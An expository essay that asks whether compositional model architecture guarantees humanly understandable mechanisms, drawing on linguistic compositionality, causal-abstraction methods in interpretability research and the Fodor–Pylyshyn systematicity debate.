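# Does compositional architecture guarantee that a model's mechanisms are humanly understandable?

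## Compositional structure, mechanisms and what it means to understand them

In machine learning, a model is compositional when its parts and the way they connect determine what the whole model does. People often link compositionality with interpretability, which is how well a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. The link seems natural because the best-known interpretable models are compositional. A decision tree, for example, is a set of yes/no questions, each of which leads to another question or to an output. Anyone who can read the questions and follow the branches can see how the tree reached its output. Short computer programs can be understood in much the same way.

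*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints one such model in full. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, and on that data they are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use and that has more than 130 factors.

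It is less clear whether such models are readable because they are compositional. If so, any model with a compositional architecture (a design that specifies parts, their connections and a rule for combining the parts' functions) should have mechanisms that people can understand. A mechanism here is the organised set of parts and operations inside a model that produces a given behaviour.

### The principle of compositionality

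The idea comes from the study of language. In the standard formulation, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. The logician Richard Montague gave this a precise form in 1970. Let e1 to ek be expressions, let F be a grammatical rule that joins them into a longer expression, and let m be the function that assigns each expression its meaning. The language is compositional if, for every rule F, there is an operation G on meanings such that

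m(F(e1, …, ek)) = G(m(e1), …, m(ek))

whenever F applies. On the left, one builds the sentence first and then takes its meaning. On the right, one takes the meanings of the pieces first and then combines them. The two routes have to end in the same place. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism.

In "Caesar conquered Gaul", the rule F joins the noun phrase "Caesar" to the verb phrase "conquered Gaul". The meaning of "Caesar" is the man, and the meaning of "conquered Gaul" can be the set of people who conquered Gaul. G is the operation of checking whether the man belongs to the set. He does, so the sentence is true. If "Cicero" replaces "Caesar", the same G gives false, and no one has to learn the new sentence separately.

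The equation requires only that some G exists, and almost any system can meet that requirement given enough freedom in choosing the meanings. This doesn't mean that a person could work out the whole from the parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* distinguishes the claim that a sentence's meaning is a function of its parts and structure from the stronger claim that the meaning can be computed from them in a finite number of steps. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, but not the reverse, because some functions are not computable.

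The principle also does not specify what the parts are. In "the kitten sleeps quietly", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a linguist may treat "sleeps" as one part or split it into "sleep" and the present tense.

### Models as wiring and functions

In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) apply the principle to models. They describe a model in two layers. The syntax is a wiring diagram, in which boxes stand for operations and wires for the data that pass between them. The semantics assigns a set of possible values to each wire and a function to each box. Composing these functions as the diagram specifies gives the function of the whole model, so the mapping from diagram to functions preserves structure, as Montague's m does. Decision trees, neural networks and transformers (the architecture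 behind most current language models) all fit this description.

A made-up loan rule shows the two layers. A wire carries the application and splits in two. One branch runs to a box for the income test and the other to a box for the history test, and the outputs of both run to a third box, which gives the decision. So much is syntax. For the semantics, suppose the income test outputs yes if the applicant's monthly income is at least three times the monthly instalment. The history test outputs yes if the applicant has missed no payment in the past 24 months. The third box outputs "approve" if it receives two yeses and "refuse" otherwise. With x for the application, A and B for the tests and C for the third box:

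decision(x) = C(A(x), B(x))

### Four senses of "understand"

Understanding this rule can mean having any of four abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others. Most people would say that a loan officer who has read the rule understands it, without distinguishing between these abilities.

The most basic kind of understanding is being able to trace one output by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Say an applicant earns 3,200 euros a month, wants a loan with a monthly instalment of 900, and missed a payment seven months ago. The applicant passes the income test because 3,200 is more than three times 900, but fails the history test because of the missed payment, so the decision is "refuse". Lipton points out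 that a model's size and the number of steps needed to compute one output can grow at different rates. For example, a decision tree may have a huge number of nodes but only a short path from the top to any one answer.

Predicting new outputs is a different ability. The loan officer knows, without calculating anything, that the rule excludes everyone with a recent missed payment, however rich, so she can predict the decision for a whole class of cases at once. Prediction does not strictly require reading the rule, though. A colleague who has never read it but has watched a thousand decisions may predict the next one quite well, then be badly wrong about an unusual applicant.

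There are also what-if questions, some of which concern the input. Rudin gives the example of a refused applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Others concern the parts. If the bank shortened the history test from 24 months to six, the applicant above would get the loan. Tull and colleagues call such changes diagram surgery, in which one replaces a box and works out the effect on the output.

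The most demanding sense of understanding is being able to explain why the method works, in this case why the rule tends to pick out people who repay. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) makes a related distinction between asking why a model made one decision and asking how it solves a general class of problems. Explaining why a method works may require facts about the world as well as the model. Lipton retells the case of a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because asthma patients received more aggressive treatment. A doctor could trace the model's calculation and predict its results perfectly without knowing this. If she then used the scores to decide who needed urgent care, she would withhold from asthma patients the treatment that had been protecting them.

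### The same diagram with other functions in it

Now suppose the bank rebuilds its two tests. On the application wire, 512 unlabeled numbers replace the form with named fields. Another program has computed these numbers from the applicant's records. Each test box now holds a function trained on past loans. The third box stays the same.

The new model has the same arrangement of boxes and wires as the old one, and decision(x) = C(A(x), B(x)) still holds exactly. By the definition above, it is just as compositional.

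Suppose the learned functions are of the simplest kind, where each multiplies the 512 numbers by weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Tracing one decision then takes 1,024 multiplications and nearly as many additions. At ten seconds each, the officer would need close to six hours just to confirm that the output is "refuse", and she would have to start again to predict the outcome for the next applicant. She can work out, for instance, that raising the 317th number by 0.2 would flip the first test, but not what an applicant would have to do to raise it. Nor can she explain why the two boxes pick out people who repay, if they do. The diagram is unchanged, but nearly all she still understands from it is that a refusal means at least one test came out no.

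Even if the bank published all 1,024 weights of the rebuilt loan model, outsiders still could not make sense of it. Tull and colleagues call such models opaque and distinguish them from models whose function outsiders do not know. Rudin draws much the same distinction and counts COMPAS as secret, since its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if its owner released it. Keeping the old names on the loan model's boxes would not help either, because nothing in the wiring makes the learned function in a box labelled "income test" respond to income.

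### The argument in four premises

To get from a compositional architecture to mechanisms that people can understand, one needs something like this:

1. The parts and their arrangement determine what the whole model does.
2. These parts are the ones that do the work.
3. A person can understand each part.
4. Whoever understands the parts and the arrangement can understand the whole.

Therefore, a person can understand how the model computes.

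An architecture by itself establishes only premise 1. The designer fixes the components, their connections and the rule for combining them. Training then determines what each component computes, and premise 1 places no limit on what that can be.

Premise 2 can fail without any change in the diagram. The training procedure in the example rewards correct decisions, however the boxes divide the work. It could easily produce a first box that outputs yes for almost everybody and a second box that weighs income and history together. The diagram would still show two tests, but almost every decision would depend on the second alone. Gauderis and colleagues say that, for neural networks in general, there is "no guarantee" that architectural boundaries line up with units people can understand.

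Premise 3 corresponds to what Lipton calls decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton adds that the inputs themselves must be intelligible, which disqualifies models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. The 512 numbers are features of this kind.

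Much of Premise 4's appeal comes from language. People understand sentences they have never met before, such as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example about a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn being on television. The usual explanation is that speakers know the words and the grammar and can work out the rest. But models are often larger than sentences. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review of the field, therefore requires a model to have explicable parts and to be self-contained enough for a person to reason about it as a whole. Lipton suggests that deep decision trees and unwieldy rule lists may even be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of model types that usually count as interpretable, still caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

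All four premises of the argument must hold for the same decomposition, that is, the same way of dividing the model into parts. A defender could object that the rebuilt loan model should be divided into arithmetic operations instead of boxes, since each test box contains only multiplications, additions and one comparison, which a schoolchild understands. Premise 3 then holds, but premise 4 fails, because the officer understands every part and the whole arrangement yet predicts decisions no better than before. The defender can't rely on the boxes to show that the parts do meaningful work and then switch to the arithmetic to show that people can understand them.

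A guarantee has to hold in every case, so a single compositional model that people cannot understand is enough to refute it, and the rebuilt loan model is one. Someone might study the 512 numbers and discover what they track, but the understanding would then come from that discovery rather than from the architecture. Compositional structure may still help, perhaps a great deal and perhaps in most of the cases people care about. The original loan rule, for example, is easier to read and change because its two tests are separate.

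### Who comes near the inference

Few researchers claim that compositional architecture alone guarantees understandable mechanisms, and those who come closest usually attach conditions. In an influential early case for replacing opaque models in high-stakes decisions, Rudin argues that inherently interpretable models "provide their own explanations", and that these explanations are faithful to what the model computes. Her main examples, rule lists and point-scoring systems, are all compositional, but she does not derive their interpretability from that. She describes an interpretable model as usually constrained in form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the domain. She thinks no single definition of interpretability can cover every field. For structured data she often recommends limiting a model's size through sparsity, because she holds that people can handle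 at most about seven items at once, give or take two.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys language model designs whose internal computation is "transparent by construction". One of its five design principles is explicit modularisation, in which a router selects the modules that process each input. Gao, Meng and colleagues say this gives a clear and traceable pathway. The pathway does show which modules were active, but a module on it can be as hard to understand as either of the bank's learned tests. The trade-offs they list for the five principles mostly concern performance, such as reduced expressive power and more difficult training. However, they treat the alignment of internal variables with human concepts as a separate design principle, which suggests that they do not expect modules to produce it.

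Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that architecture is one ingredient among several. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a component that routes predictions through named concepts, but they also build interpretability into the training data, the objective and the loss functions. No suitable library of concepts existed, so they made one with over 33,000 entries and used it to annotate more than a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text. This work would have been unnecessary if the architecture alone gave the model's parts a meaning.

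Tull and colleagues argue for compositional models because of the explanations such models can offer, yet they write that compositional structure "underlies, but doesn't imply, interpretability". They treat an interpretation as extra data that somebody has to add to the diagram.

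## Why almost anything can be described as compositional

Premise 1 of the argument is that the parts and their arrangement determine the whole. This was true of both versions of the loan model, and it is hard to think of a model for which it would be false. Linguists and logicians ran into the same problem with languages. Between 1983 and 1994, three of them published mathematical results that seemed to show that any language can be given a compositional semantics. In 2025, a group of computer scientists proved a similar result about neural networks and the algorithms that people claim to find in them.

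All these results depend on being free to choose the parts, what they mean or how they combine. But choosing parts only to satisfy premise 1 gives no reason to believe premise 2, that these parts produce the model's behavior.

### How a language can fail to be compositional

Montague's condition requires only that each grammatical rule has some matching operation G on meanings. *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (Westerståhl, 1998) explains that, leaving aside a technicality, an assignment of meanings is compositional exactly when replacing parts with synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole. To show that a language is not compositional, one must find two expressions that have the same meaning but produce different meanings when placed in the same construction.

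In a toy language, a1 and a2 both mean 1, b means 7, and a single grammatical rule attaches b to the word before it. The string a1b means 2, and the string a2b means 3. If this language were compositional, a function G would determine the meaning of each string from the meanings of its parts. But G(1, 7) would have to equal both 2 and 3, and a function can't give two values for the same inputs.

Natural languages seem to contain such cases. Westerståhl takes one from the semanticists Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof. "A man is walking in the park" and "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so anyone who equates meaning with truth conditions has to count them as synonyms. But when "He whistles" follows the first sentence, "he" refers to the man in the park, whereas when it follows the second, it is unclear who "he" could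 be. Combining each synonym with the same sentence in the same way therefore gives results that differ in meaning.

### Three ways to remove the failure

Theo Janssen's 1983 theorem shows that such failures can be removed by changing the grammar. It applies to any recursively enumerable set of strings, meaning a set whose members a computer program could list one after another, whatever meanings the strings have. Janssen proved that some set of grammatical operations produces these strings, and that a matching set of operations on meanings makes the whole system compositional without changing what any string means. In the toy language, one could replace the single rule for attaching b with two rules, one that applies only to a1 and one that applies only to a2. The first rule is paired with a meaning operation that gives 2, and the second with one that gives 3. Then a1b and a2b no longer have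 the same structure, so they no longer count against compositionality.

Johan van Benthem gave an argument in 1986 that keeps the grammar fixed. He assumed that the grammar is a free algebra, roughly one in which every complex expression is built from the basic words in exactly one way. We can then give each word any meaning and match each grammatical rule with any operation that takes the right number of inputs. These choices determine exactly one meaning for every complex expression, and the result is compositional. For example, let "2" mean two and "3" mean three, and match the rule that joins two numerals with a plus sign to multiplication. Then "2 + 3" means six, and longer sums are interpreted in the same way. This reading of arithmetic is odd but compositional. Van Benthem concluded that compositionality by itself does not significantly constrain a theory of meaning.

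In 1994 Wlodek Zadrozny changed the meanings instead. For any language whose strings combine by concatenation (one string written after another, here shown by a dot), and for any assignment of meanings m, he constructed a new assignment µ with two properties:

µ(s.t) = µ(s)(µ(t))

µ(s)(s) = m(s)

The first equation makes the new meaning of s a function that, when applied to the new meaning of t, gives the new meaning of the combined string. The second equation lets us recover the old meanings, because applying the new meaning of s to the string s returns the old meaning of s.

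In the toy language, µ(a1) works like a long list. Given the string a1, it returns 1. Given µ(b), it returns µ(a1.b), which returns 2 for the string a1b. The list for a2 also starts with 1, but its entry for µ(b) leads to 3. Since the lists differ, a1 and a2 are no longer synonyms, so their different results with b no longer violate compositionality. Such lists can contain one another in a circle, which ordinary set theory forbids, so Zadrozny used an alternative theory that allows it. Westerståhl shows that ordinary sets would have worked almost as well.

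### Fixing the grammar and the meanings first

Westerståhl's reply includes a way to get the same effect with almost no mathematics. Pair every expression with its own meaning, and call the pair the new meaning:

| Expression | Old meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | (a1, 1) |
| a2 | 1 | (a2, 1) |
| b | 7 | (b, 7) |
| a1b | 2 | (a1b, 2) |
| a2b | 3 | (a2b, 3) |

The new operation maps (a1, 1) and (b, 7) to (a1b, 2), and it maps (a2, 1) and (b, 7) to (a2b, 3). The inputs now differ, so the outputs may differ too. No two expressions share a meaning any more, and an assignment without synonyms is automatically compositional.

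But the new operation doesn't explain why a1b means 2. It is just a table of the old answers, indexed by the words themselves. Suppose the language gains a word a3 that also means 1. The table has no entry for a3b, and the other entries don't help to work one out. So this version of compositionality doesn't explain how speakers understand new sentences.

Westerståhl thinks we learn no more about compositionality from the three earlier results than from this trick. Janssen's theorem ignores the language's original structure, but we can only ask whether a language is compositional relative to a given structure. Van Benthem's argument works only if nobody has prior views about what complex expressions mean. In the toy language, once a1 and a2 both mean 1, every choice of operation gives a1b and a2b the same meaning. The method therefore produces a compositional language, but not the original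 one, in which one of those expressions means 2 and the other means 3. Zadrozny's construction, like the table above, gives a1 and a2 different meanings only to save the principle of compositionality.

Others have drawn stronger conclusions from the three men's work than they did themselves. Janssen warned that such results do not help anyone find an interesting theory of meaning. Zadrozny said only that compositionality is "formally vacuous", and he knew that semanticists would want further constraints. Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier in 1998, and Josh Dever in 1999, disputed Zadrozny's conclusion.

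The principle of compositionality is a substantive claim if the grammar and the meanings are chosen for reasons other than making it true. Linguists have independent evidence about grammar. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test of whether a speaker can move a string of words to the front of a sentence. "The book fell, the boy believed" is acceptable English, which suggests that "the book fell" is a real part of "the boy believed the book fell". Speakers also have firm judgements about which sentences mean the same, which provide evidence about meaning. Given both kinds of evidence, the principle can fail, so finding a theory that satisfies it is an achievement.

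Groenendijk and Stokhof's own solution to the whistling man is an example. They replaced truth conditions with a "dynamic" notion of meaning, on which a sentence's meaning includes what it makes available to later pronouns. This gives the two opening sentences different meanings, as the pairing trick does, but it also provides a reason for the difference, and the same reason applies to sentences nobody had in mind when they proposed the notion.

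Even a fixed grammar and fixed word meanings are not quite enough, as Zoltán Gendler Szabó showed with an invented language called Crypto-English. It has the same words and grammar as English, and nearly all its sentences mean what they do in English. But "Elephants are grey" means that Julius Caesar conquered Gaul, and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" means that elephants are grey. Any synonyms of these two sentences swap meanings too, so Crypto-English passes the substitution test if English does. Yet someone who knew every word and rule of English would get these sentences wrong, so their words and structure evidently don't determine what they mean. The operation that combines meanings has a built-in exception for them. One remedy is to require the same combining function for every possible human language, which rules out exceptions tailored to one of them.

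### Checking an algorithm against a network

The designer of the loan model chose its components, so nobody could rearrange the syntax afterwards to fit a theory. But people who study trained networks rarely explain them in terms of the designer's components. They propose a simpler algorithm with its own parts and claim that the network carries it out, which again leaves them free to choose the parts. Causal abstraction is a standard way to test such claims.

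Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it through interventions, which are changes that a researcher makes to a system while it runs. Let L be the low-level system (the network) and H the high-level algorithm. The function ω translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if

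τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place, as in Montague's equation.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both pairs. An obvious algorithm computes B1 (are the first two objects the same?) and B2 (are the last two the same?), and answers yes if B1 and B2 agree.

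To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers mostly use interchange interventions, in which they give a part the value it would have had on a different input. Suppose the base input is circle, circle, star, moon. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no. The source input is circle, square, star, star, which also gives no. If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes B1 from the source, both B1 and B2 are "different", so the answer becomes yes, which neither input gives on its own. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by overwriting the activations that supposedly hold B1 with those from the source run. The trial succeeds if the network also answers yes. The share of successful trials is the interchange intervention accuracy.

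*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match of this kind doesn't by itself show where in the network B1 is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore requires a separate group of neurons for each of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues give a small hand-made network that does this. One of its neurons outputs x1 − x2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and its neighbour does the same with x2 − x1. The two outputs are equal exactly when the first two inputs are, so this pair of neurons holds B1.

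Training does not usually produce such a neat arrangement. When Geiger and colleagues examined a network trained on this task in 2024, they could not find separate groups of neurons for B1 and B2, but they did find the algorithm after a rotation. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A rotation replaces these axes with new ones, each mixing many neurons. The researcher converts the activations to the new axes, makes the swap there and converts back.

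Such a reversible conversion is usually called an alignment map. In distributed alignment search, the most common method of this kind, researchers choose an algorithm in advance and use gradient descent to find a map under which the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. The training thus favours any map that scores well on the test, whatever the reason.

### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function within each layer. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction, for interchange interventions, of every network that meets five assumptions:

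- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

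Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though not always true. They show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

The proof is much like Westerståhl's table. Different inputs never produce the same activations, so the activations uniquely label the input, just as each pair in the table contains the expression it belongs to. A sufficiently complicated map can convert this label into whatever value the algorithm's variable should have and put that value on its own axis. The spare neurons keep the rest of the information. After a swap, mapping back gives activations that produce the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Geiger and colleagues also note the resemblance to the results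 of Janssen and van Benthem.

A map that exists in theory could still be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues searched for some, using small reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They started with a three-layer network that had been trained to compare two pairs and did so almost perfectly. With linear maps, the accuracy for the algorithm above dropped sharply in the third layer. With the more powerful maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the drop disappeared, though a researcher who had used only linear maps might have taken it as a finding about where the network makes its comparisons. The most complex maps even reached over 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

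Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on a task called indirect object identification. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but with non-linear maps the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. It fitted the smallest models less well after full training than before. The largest began to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every step from the start.

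An untrained language model can't be using an algorithm for a task it can't do. But the map had been trained on the algorithm's answers and had eight layers to store what it learned, so it played the same role as the table of old answers in the toy language. Anyone who took the result as a discovery about the model would get its outputs right but misidentify its parts, which is how premise 2 fails. This evidence also goes further than the theorem, since an untrained model violates the fifth assumption.

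In practice, though, one of the candidate algorithms for the pairs task didn't fit. It just copies the first object and works out the answer from there, and it stayed around 50 percent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it. Geiger and colleagues take the difficulty as a sign of how contrived the required maps are.

The dilemma in the title is which maps to allow. If researchers allow only linear maps, the test can fail, but they have assumed that the network stores its variables linearly. Allowing all maps removes that assumption but guarantees that the test succeeds. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled option in between.

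### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that plain groups of neurons cause a problem similar to the one caused by exotic maps. They used networks small enough for a computer to go through the possible explanations. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

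They searched in two ways, matching the two main strategies in the field. First, they removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 remaining pieces, or circuits, that still computed XOR without error. On average, they could read each circuit's neurons as logic gates in 535.8 ways that fitted the activations, which makes over 45,000 explanations for one tiny network. Second, they started from two formulas for XOR and looked for ways to map them onto groups of neurons so that interchange interventions succeeded every time. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each formula.

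Two formulas can compute XOR through different inner steps. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true. Their outputs always match, but when both inputs are 1, the two inner steps of the first formula both give 1, while those of the second both give 0. As explanations of a network, the two formulas therefore imply different answers to whether it ever detects that both inputs are on.

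Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

These are toy networks, and XOR has only four input cases, so we might expect many mechanisms to fit. The number of explanations did fall when a network had to compute several gates at once, though the decline stopped being significant after four. Size alone doesn't seem to reduce the number. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the network as a whole has any valid circuit, it has at least that many.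 Nobody can run the full count on a large language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to go away at that scale should show why.

Whether it matters that so many explanations pass the test depends on what they are for. If people only want to predict and control the behaviour they tested, any of the 45,000 explanations may be enough, and Méloux and colleagues treat this as a defensible position. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise accepts that the alignment between a given pair of causal models is not unique and still uses such alignments to compare networks. But premise 2 is about which parts produce the behaviour, and a test that thousands of incompatible explanations pass can't establish that.

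### Restricting the maps

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues give a reason to prefer linear ones. If a linear function can read off a variable, later parts of the network can easily read it too, so the network is more likely to use it. The Pythia results also support this preference, because the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

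*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead as well. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly gives singular subjects singular verbs. Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but that has no effect on the rest of the model. We then choose an alignment map with an axis halfway between this idle neuron and the direction that controls the number of the verb. We run the model on a sentence about a man and replace the value on this axis with the value from a sentence about a woman. The idle neuron differs by 2 between the sentences, and the axis points equally in both directions, so the swap moves the state by 1 along the idle neuron and by 1 along the verb direction. If that is far enough, the verb becomes plural. The test would then credit the model with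 a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, although the neuron that supplied the information has no effect on the model's behavior.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers any layer with one direction that separates inputs by some property and another that steers the output. If the groups of inputs are far enough apart, a reversible linear map exists that makes the first direction appear to control the second, even if the two are unrelated. They call the result a parasite feature. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions.

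Sutter and colleagues also found parasites in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Pythia-1b they obtained the nonsensical rule about women and plural verbs without adding any neurons. The other case, in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. A published benchmark had suggested that the model adds two-digit numbers with a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to locate this variable, but the more flexible map succeeded, and a swap could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions that the map had found. If the model carried the one there, it should have become much worse at addition. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after deleting two random dimensions. This is strong but not conclusive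 evidence that the model adds without these dimensions, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Allowing only the simplest maps could hide the mechanism that people are looking for, because some networks do seem to store information in non-linear ways. Researchers have found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that some small recurrent networks use the size of a vector to store a symbol's position in a sequence.

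### Generalisation and simplicity

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem and still keep the definition. They grant that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, because people can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains anything. People almost always want to know what the system will do with inputs that nobody has tried, or after more training, rather than just how it handles one fixed set of inputs.

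A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces might be using the algorithm with B1 and B2. If so, and if the child can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the same algorithm should work for arrows without further practice. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or covered less than it seemed to. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar result for language models. Jing Huang and others used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a model, which helped predict whether the model would get variants of a task right, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

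The maps for indirect objects do badly on this kind of test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, and the parasite features also passed on held-out data. New examples of the same kind are evidently too easy a test. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the proposed mechanism, and someone has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

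Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. This works well against the extreme cases, because a table of all the old answers is as long as the language itself, and an eight-layer alignment map is hardly simpler than what it is supposed to explain. Gauderis and colleagues build their account on this idea, choosing between decompositions by description length. Simplicity is much less useful for choosing among the remaining candidates. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to identify a single explanation, and they doubt that a mechanism should be rejected because it has one more node than an entirely different one.

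### What to settle beforehand

Gauderis and colleagues grant that any model can be framed compositionally, and add that doing so is useful only with a specific goal in mind. The results above suggest what else has to be in place before the claim "this model is compositional" can turn out false:

- **The parts.** Some evidence other than the success of the decomposition has to determine what counts as a part. For a network, this includes the kinds of alignment map that the researcher will accept.
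- **What the parts and the whole mean.** Van Benthem's argument needs freedom over the meanings of complex expressions, and Zadrozny's needs it over all of them. In a model, the corresponding step is to write down what each part is supposed to compute and which outputs the parts have to account for.
- **The rule of combination.** It has to be the same throughout, with no list of exceptions as in Crypto-English.
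- **The range of tests.** This covers the inputs and the interventions, including some that would expose a part that the model does not use.

Suppose an analyst at the bank claims that the first box of the rebuilt loan model is an income test after all, if the 512 numbers are read through the right map. If she found that map by trying many until one fitted, her finding may reflect the map more than the box. She would have a real result if she had first limited herself to, say, a single weighted sum of the 512 numbers that should track monthly income. She could then run three checks, any of which could fail: whether the sum still tracks income for self-employed applicants, whom she had left out of the search; whether swapping its value between two applicants changes the box's answer as it would change an income test's; and whether removing it makes the box worse at its job.

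## Systematicity and the structure of representations

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts must have parts, because people who can think one thought can also think others that rearrange its elements. They were criticizing connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple connected units, much like today's artificial neural networks.

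If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, anything that thinks as flexibly as people do has representations with parts, and these parts cause its behaviour. That would partly support premise 2, but it would not show that anyone can tell what the parts are. One reply to them describes how to build representations whose parts can be recovered exactly, but only by someone who knows how to decode them.

### From abilities to parts

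Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the observation that native English speakers who know how to say that John loves the girl also know how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book might know only one of these sentences, since one can learn any page without learning the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn call abilities that come in such clusters systematic.

They hold that thought is systematic too, in animals as well as people. It would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the reverse. People who can make one inference can also make similar ones. Someone who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can draw the same conclusion from a longer list of names.

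To explain this, Fodor and Pylyshyn suppose that mental representations have constituents, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how these constituents fit together. They call a system with both features Classical. A simple Classical machine writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there. The rule works for A&B and for much longer expressions because it depends only on their form. In the same way, the thought that John loves the girl has the same constituents as the thought that the girl loves John, so a mind that can build one can build the other.

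The constituents must also mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference would fail if "slower than" meant one thing for turtles and another for rabbits. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the dispute is usually about whether thoughts have meaningful constituents and whether these contribute the same thing to every thought they occur in, though people often describe it as a dispute about compositionality.

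Fodor and Pylyshyn describe the simplest network that infers A from A&B, in which activity in a node standing for A&B excites a node standing for A. The first node does not contain the second, even though its label contains the letter A. Nothing in this architecture ensures that a network that can make one inference can also make similar ones. One could just as easily build a network that draws conclusions only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays, or one that simplifies lists of one, three or five items but not two, four or six.

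A connectionist could choose to build only systematic networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that it is "not enough just to stipulate systematicity", because a theory of the mind must also explain what mechanism enforces it. The only such mechanism they know of is Classical. They conclude that connectionist networks either implement a Classical system, in which case connectionism describes the hardware rather than the mind, or leave systematicity unexplained.

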